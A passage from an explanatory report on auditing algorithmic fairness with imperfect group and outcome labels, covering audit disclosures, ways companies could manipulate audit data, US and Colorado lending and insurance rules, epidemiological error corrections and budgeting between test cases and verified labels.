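Tomar recommends that audits disclose the methods considered, the rule for choosing between them, and which methods made identical predictions. To help readers interpret the comparison, Tomar also recommends reporting how often a rerun changes the result, how many labels are available, and whether some groups lose more labels than others. The remaining disclosures concern who is harmed. They are the gaps between combined groups such as Black women and White men, accuracy for the worst-off group, and how often a different group becomes the worst off.

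According to Tomar, New York City's Local Law 144 already requires companies to report hiring tools' results by sex, race and their combinations, along with the number of people whose group is unknown. However, its rules let companies leave out categories with under 2% of the data, which could include the groups whose labels are least accurate.

None of Tomar's nine items covers how often the available labels are wrong. An audit report should also state what the auditor used as the reference group and give the label's error rates separately for each outcome.

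### When the company controls the records

A company that supplies its own group labels can pass an audit without changing any decisions. Suppose the first insurer had correct labels, with 160 of B's 1,000 applicants denied. Relabelling 11 of those 160 as members of A would bring the disparity below 5 points, and so would listing 12 of them as "unknown". After the relabelling, the label's sensitivity would still be 98.9%, so an accuracy check that ignored outcomes would show almost no errors.

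Choosing which records to hand over can have the same effect. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) examines how a company could alter an audit dataset to appear compliant and which statistical tests might detect the changes. An auditor can make such manipulation harder by drawing the sample from a complete log of decisions, choosing the labelling method before seeing the outcomes, and checking labels separately for people the company accepted and people it rejected.

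Accurate records do not stop a company from changing its model after the audit. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much room this leaves. The auditor checks *B* records, and the company must keep its decisions on those but can change any others. The gap in selection rates can then grow by at least:

(*N* − *B*) / size of the larger group

*N* is the number of decisions that would widen the gap if the company reversed them. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the model approves 600 in the favoured group and 500 in the other. The company could approve the 400 rejected people in the favoured group and reject the 500 approved people in the other, so *N* is 900. Even if the auditor picks the best 300 records to check, the gap can grow by 60 points, from 10 to 70.

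This is a worst case, because it assumes a company can choose any decision for any unaudited person. The changes were smaller when Verma and colleagues used real classifiers. Larger audits reduced the possible change but did not eliminate it, so an auditor also needs to check decisions after the model is in use.

### Inferred race in US regulation

US regulators have used borrowers' inferred race to penalise lenders. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) inferred race in a series of car-loan cases, which Xin and colleagues trace to an action against Ally Bank in 2013. The CFPB and the Justice Department ordered Ally to pay borrowers $80 million. In a 2015 report, Republican staff of a House committee called the CFPB's work "junk science".

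The legal basis for such cases was disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral practice can be illegal if it harms one group more than another without adequate justification. The CFPB no longer accepts this doctrine for lending. According to its page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, a final rule of 22 April 2026 removed the "effects test" and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) gives the rule's effective date as 21 July and notes that courts may disagree with the CFPB.

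The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued to challenge the CFPB's rule, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Lenders remain subject to state law, and American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict anti-discrimination rules.

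Colorado requires insurers to fix unfair discrimination but has no official test for finding it. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires insurers to remedy any unfair discrimination they detect through the Division's testing requirements. It took effect on 15 October 2025 and covers life, car and health insurance, according to a notice from the Division. But the Division has not turned its 2023 draft into a rule. Its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* responds to life insurers who asked what to report when no testing rules existed. The version reissued on 10 June 2026 excuses life, car and health insurers from describing their tests until the Division adopts standards, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*.

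Xin and colleagues list New York's Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 and Colorado's draft among the frameworks that include the possibility of inferring race when insurers have no direct data on it.

### Testing with imperfect labels and acting on the results

The main argument for testing with inferred race is that the alternative is often no test. When rules stop companies from collecting data on race, neither the companies nor their regulators can see a disparity. The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) supported Colorado's aim but suggested changes to the design of its test.

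The objection is that a penalty needs stronger evidence than inferred labels usually provide. As the North Carolina premiums showed, a company could pay for a disparity that is partly an artefact of where people live. Inferred labels also cannot establish which customers belong to the harmed group. Xin and colleagues conclude that regulators should treat tests based on inferred labels as a diagnostic tool, not a definitive measure of discrimination.

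That rule is sensible for findings of discrimination, but it should apply equally to findings of fairness. Colorado's draft would require further investigation of an insurer only if its measured disparity was too large, even though label errors can hide a disparity. A regulator could set a lower limit for the first test, then ask a sample of applicants for their race before clearing or penalising a company near the limit. Sometimes the law or customers' reluctance keeps companies from asking. For those cases, Xin and colleagues point to a UK government proposal for trusted third parties to hold the demographic data and link it to companies' decisions without revealing anyone's group to the company.

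## Which epidemiological assumptions hold in a model audit

Corrections for label error come from studies where the outcome is a disease or a death. In a model audit, the outcome is often the model's mistake, and the records that hold the group label may also be the model's input. An auditor therefore has to check assumptions that an epidemiologist could often take for granted.

### Label errors unrelated to the model's mistakes

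The simplest corrections require nondifferential error, which means that within each true group, the labels must be as accurate for the patients the model missed as for those it found. Death certificates show how an outcome can influence a label directly. *Cause of Death Affects Racial Classification on Death Certificates* (Noymer, Penner and Saperstein, 2011) compared the race on about 22,800 US certificates from 1993 with the race that an informant, usually the next of kin, later gave. After adjusting for the informant's answer, the researchers found that certificates for people who died of cirrhosis had 2.9 times the odds of listing them as American Indian, and certificates for homicide victims had 2.4 times the odds of listing them as Black. They suspect that stereotypes about who dies in these ways influence the people who complete the forms. The effect on the official count of Black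 homicide victims was modest, since informants would have given another race for 204 of the 12,937, or 1.6%.

A registration clerk cannot know whether a model will miss a patient's disease, so in most audits the model's errors are unlikely to affect the recorded group label directly. It is more plausible that the two kinds of error share a cause. For example, a patient with few visits may have a sparse health record, which gives the model less information and staff fewer chances to correct a wrong race entry.

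Sparse records can then distort an audit in the same way city residence did in the earlier example. There, half of group B had both less accurate labels (50% sensitivity instead of 90%) and more missed diagnoses (40% instead of 20%), so a true disparity of 20 percentage points appeared as 12.8.

An auditor could look for this problem by comparing the label's sensitivity for missed and found patients, which would be 63% and 73% with those figures. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the auditor would need about 370 verified members of B with each outcome, but B has only 300 missed patients. About 20 verified members with each kind of record would usually reveal the difference between sparse and full records, and the auditor could then correct the counts for each kind separately. Checking label accuracy against a suspected common cause can therefore require far fewer verified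 patients than checking it against the model's mistakes.

The assumption is most likely to hold when the label and the model's output are based on different information, for example when patients fill in a form at registration and the model receives only an X-ray. It can still fail in that case, because a patient too ill to complete the form may also have an unusual X-ray.

### Error rates from another dataset

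An auditor who cannot verify labels locally may use error rates from another hospital or a published study. This requires an assumption that epidemiologists call transportability. *Exposure Measurement Error Correction in Longitudinal Studies With Discrete Outcomes* defines it as true and recorded values having the same underlying relationship in both studies.

The assumption can fail when staff collect labels in different ways. Funeral directors in North Carolina told researchers informally that they record an American Indian identity only when there is an obvious sign of tribal membership, according to *Challenges with misclassification of American Indian/Alaska Native race and Hispanic ethnicity*. Others may rely on skin colour, clothing, tattoos or a conversation with the family. Error rates can also differ between populations within one hospital system, as they did between remote and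 city hospitals in Western Australia.

Fiedler, who studied language models that grade other models' answers, suggests estimating sensitivity + specificity − 1 in each setting and checking whether the difference between the estimates is close to zero. In one of Fiedler's simulations, where this figure was 0.3 for one model's answers and 0.6 for the other's, correcting both scores with shared error rates gave a worse comparison than leaving them uncorrected. A small sample gives a wide confidence interval, so an interval that includes zero does not prove that the error rates transfer. On mathematics questions, one grader's figures were 0.40 and 0.52, but the interval for the difference just included zero.

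For a small group, it is also not enough for the borrowed sensitivity and specificity to have the same sum as the true values. In the running example, the true sensitivity is 0.70 and the specificity is 0.98. Borrowed rates of 0.73 and 0.95 have the same sum, but they would turn a true disparity of 20 points into a corrected disparity of 34. An auditor should therefore compare specificity separately. Verifying the group labels of 300 local people outside B would estimate a specificity of 98% to within about 1.6 points, but the corrected disparity could still be anywhere from about 17 to 26 points.

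When error rates can't be checked locally, *Regression calibration for time-to-event outcomes* advises closely comparing the population they came from with the one they will be applied to, especially on factors related to the errors. For group labels, those factors include how staff ask the question, how many people are multiracial and how many live in cities. If the populations differ on these factors, a range of error rates is easier to defend than a single pair borrowed from the other population.

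### A correct outcome

Every example so far has assumed that the diagnosis is right. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of wrong outcome labels. They kept each model fixed, flipped up to 30% of the outcome labels in the test data at random, and measured the change in calibration error, the gap between a model's predicted probabilities and how often it is right. The datasets covered income, employment, insurance, credit and online comments. For the same level of label error, the percentage change in calibration error was on average 1.5 times larger for the smallest group than for the largest.

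That figure compares percentage changes, so it depends partly on how well calibrated the model initially was for each group. The experiment also treated the group labels as correct and spread the errors evenly. Real errors are often uneven. *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*, by Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi, describes datasets whose outcome labels are wrong at different rates for different groups.

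An outcome can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) discusses a US model used to choose patients for extra care by predicting their health spending. The model would have passed an audit against spending, because it predicted spending well for both Black and White patients. But Black patients had more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score, since poorer access to care had kept their spending down.

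Mhasawade and colleagues show that predicting a biased proxy more accurately, for example by adding race as an input, can create unfairness in the outcome that matters. They also describe a partial check, in which the auditor finds a second measure, perhaps a laboratory result, that reflects true need and has no other link to group. If patients with the same score differ by group on that measure, they also differ in need. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because a noisy measure can hide one.

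Errors in the outcome and group labels can combine. Suppose doctors in the running example never diagnosed half of the 300 patients in B whom the model missed. The false negative rate then excludes those 150 patients.

| What the auditor corrects | Disparity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.7 points |
| Group labels only | 7.6 points |
| Diagnoses only | 15.3 points |
| Both | 20.0 points |

Each correction helps here because the two errors are unrelated. Suppose instead that both errors come from the same overstretched clinics, so that the 150 undiagnosed patients include all 90 of B's missed patients whom the records place in A. The uncorrected disparity is then 10.7 points, and correcting only the group labels lowers it to 7.6, further from the true 20. An auditor who sampled only diagnosed patients would not detect this, because the sample would leave out the people for whom both records are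 wrong.

### Correcting several errors together

Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference*, set out a procedure for such cases:

1. Describe the ideal study, and list the assumptions under which the real one would give the same answer.
2. Draw a causal diagram of the plausible ways in which those assumptions could fail.
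3. Correct for all of these failures in a single analysis.

The ideal audit would include every eligible patient, ask each patient which group they belong to, and use a diagnosis that did not depend on the original doctor. Comparing the real audit with this ideal would reveal the undiagnosed patients, whom checking the labels alone would miss.

In the third step, the researchers draw each person's true exposure based on the recorded exposure and outcome. They then draw the true outcome based on the recorded outcome and the exposure just drawn. They weight the people still in the study so that they also represent those who are absent. They repeat this many times with different assumed error rates. An auditor would instead draw each patient's group and disease, and both draws should take account of the model's prediction.

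Wijesuriya and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated datasets modelled on a study of breastfeeding and asthma. The true risk ratio was 0.51. The joint correction gave an average estimate of 0.50, compared with 0.73 without correction. Correcting for one problem at a time mostly gave averages between 0.71 and 0.76, but correcting only for errors in the asthma reports gave very unstable estimates that averaged 13.5.

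The joint analysis needs an assumed size for every error, which the auditor cannot estimate from the audited data. It may also change the estimate only slightly, as it did in the real breastfeeding study. An older alternative corrects the errors one at a time, starting with the last to arise, but the result can depend on the order the analyst chooses.

### A stroke detector and an imperfect diagnosis

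*The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan* (Halil, Sitnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial software on 1,419 emergency scans at a Bulgarian hospital and applied an epidemiological correction to the diagnosis, but not to group labels. The software flagged 119 of the 201 scans with a confirmed ischaemic stroke, a sensitivity of 59.2%, and only 2 of the other 1,218.

The reference diagnosis came from two radiologists, supplemented by follow-up scans where available and a neurologist's assessment. To allow for errors in this diagnosis, the researchers tried nine combinations of its sensitivity and specificity. Six were incompatible with the data. If the diagnosis missed 3% of strokes regardless of the software's result, it should have missed three or four of the strokes the software flagged, but only two flagged scans had no stroke diagnosis. The three remaining combinations put the software's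 true sensitivity between 59.6% and 72.8%. A second analysis drew the error rates at random, and only 15 of 50,000 draws were compatible with the data.

Halil and colleagues conclude that the diagnosis must catch more than about 98.3% of strokes. This follows only if the diagnosis and the software make unrelated errors, which is doubtful. Up to a third of these strokes show no clear sign on an early scan, so radiologists and the software may well miss the same ones. The two flagged scans without a diagnosis give no information about strokes that both missed. If both missed 50 strokes, the software's sensitivity would be 119 out of 251, or 47%, well below the corrected range.

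The same problem would affect a comparison between men and women. The auditor would need the diagnosis's error rates separately for flagged and unflagged patients of each sex.

### Verifying a sample

When confirming every diagnosis is too expensive, an auditor can confirm some and estimate the rest. Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, assume that the auditor knows the group, the model's score and some other characteristics for everyone, but the true outcome only for a small random sample. Within each group, they use the sample to predict the probability of disease, *m*, from the score and the other characteristics. They then put *m* in place of the missing outcome:

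FNR(*a*) = Σ *I* · *m* · (1 − *Ŷ*) / Σ *I* · *m*

As in the earlier formula, *I* marks members of group *a* and *Ŷ* is 1 for flagged patients. The sums cover patients without a confirmed diagnosis. The prediction can be imperfect for individuals without biasing the audit in large samples, as long as its inputs include the score and the model's decision. Fitting the prediction then makes the predicted number of sick patients match the actual number in the sample, among both flagged and unflagged patients.

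In two real audits, one of health records and one of medical images, the method cut the variance of the estimates by about half, an effect similar to doubling the number of confirmed diagnoses. This can save clinicians substantial time, because Gao and Gronsbell note that reading one discharge summary can take up to ten minutes.

The method assumes that the group labels are correct. If they are wrong, it would give a more precise estimate of the disparity between mislabeled groups. An auditor can reverse the roles of group and diagnosis by verifying the group for a random sample and predicting it for everyone else, as multiple imputation does. If the diagnosis is also uncertain, the auditor needs to verify both for some patients, because checking both in the same patient is the only way to learn whether the two errors occur together.

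### Labels that arrive late

A random sample of labelled patients represents all patients only if having a label is unrelated to the outcome. Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, studied this in the records of 5.3 million US primary care patients whose race or ethnicity eventually reached a national registry. The label arrived late for 73% of them, and took at least 60 days for more than half. Patients with late labels were older and less healthy, and had more visits. White patients were overrepresented among them and Hispanic patients were underrepresented.

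Sparse records were therefore not the main problem here. Patients with long histories could also lack a label, perhaps because of how particular record systems handle or transmit data. An auditor who assumed that missing labels belonged mostly to people who rarely saw a doctor would have been wrong about the direction of the association between doctor visits and missing labels.

The researchers reconstructed the data an analyst would have had just after the first quarter of 2018, when 59% of that quarter's 1.8 million patients had a recorded race. They compared it with the data for the same quarter after every label had arrived. The early data underestimated the share of Hispanic patients who had a standard diabetes test by 5.6 percentage points. Across six health measures and five groups, the average error was 2.15 points.

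Errors in the gaps between groups were smaller, averaging 0.6 to 2.1 points depending on the measure, because most rates were too low and part of the error cancelled out. Local estimates had larger errors. In Arkansas, early data showed almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, but the full data showed a gap of more than 5 points. In individual practices, 13% of the estimates were wrong by more than 10 points.

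Inferring missing race data from names and addresses reduced the average error in the groups' rates for all six measures, but it significantly reduced the error in the gaps between groups for only three.

Gosciak and colleagues compared health outcomes rather than a model's errors, and left out about 900,000 patients whose race data were never received or were unusable. The delays they measured also include the time practices took to send data to the registry, so a hospital auditing its own files might find shorter ones. The study still suggests that an auditor can keep the cases and outcomes fixed, rerun the audit as labels arrive, and check whether the disparity changes. If it does, the patients who are still unlabelled probably differ from the labelled ones too.

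### More test cases or more verified labels

An auditor with a fixed budget has to divide it between test cases and verified labels. Test cases can be expensive to collect when a disease is uncommon. Halil and colleagues calculated that estimating the stroke software's sensitivity to within 5 points would take 366 strokes, and that finding them would require about 2,578 scans. The same precision for a group that makes up a tenth of patients would require about 25,800 scans.

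Suppose the auditor in the running example has $50,000. Each sick patient with a confirmed diagnosis costs $10, and each verified group label costs $50 because reaching people takes several calls. The auditor divides the calls optimally between recorded groups and outcomes, and corrects the estimated disparity using predictive values. The table shows the estimate's approximate root mean square error, a measure of typical error that combines bias and chance.

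| Sick patients | Verified labels | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 5.2 points |
| 4,500 | 100 | 7.8 points |
| 4,000 | 200 | 5.7 points |
| 3,000 | 400 | 4.3 points |
| 2,000 | 600 | 4.0 points |
| 833 | 833 | 5.1 points |

Without verification, most of the error is a bias of 4.7 points, which adding cases would not reduce. But verifying only 100 or 200 labels is worse than verifying none, because the correction adds more random error than it removes in bias. The best plan is to cut the number of cases by more than half and spend the savings on verifying about 600 labels. If cases cost more, the balance shifts further toward verified labels.

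An auditor needs fewer verified labels if they can defend the assumption of nondifferential error, meaning that the group labels have the same sensitivity and specificity for both outcomes. With 4,000 cases and 200 verified labels, the estimate's typical error is about 4.2 points under this assumption, compared with 5.7 without it.

The better plan also depends on the size of the true disparity. If the model missed 15% of B's patients instead of 30%, the true disparity would be 5 points. Spending everything on cases would then give a typical error of about 2 points, compared with nearly 3 for the plan with 600 verified labels. That comparison holds only if the label errors are nondifferential, which an auditor cannot test without verifying some labels.

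Since the auditor does not yet know the error rates or the disparity, it makes sense to spend the budget in stages. Lee and colleagues propose an adaptive strategy like this for building the verified sample when a language model grades answers, and it shortens the confidence interval. In a group audit, the first hundred or so calls should include people recorded inside and outside B, and patients with sparse and full records. The auditor should then spend the rest mainly on labels if their accuracy varies sharply between those sets, or on cases if the labels prove nearly perfect.
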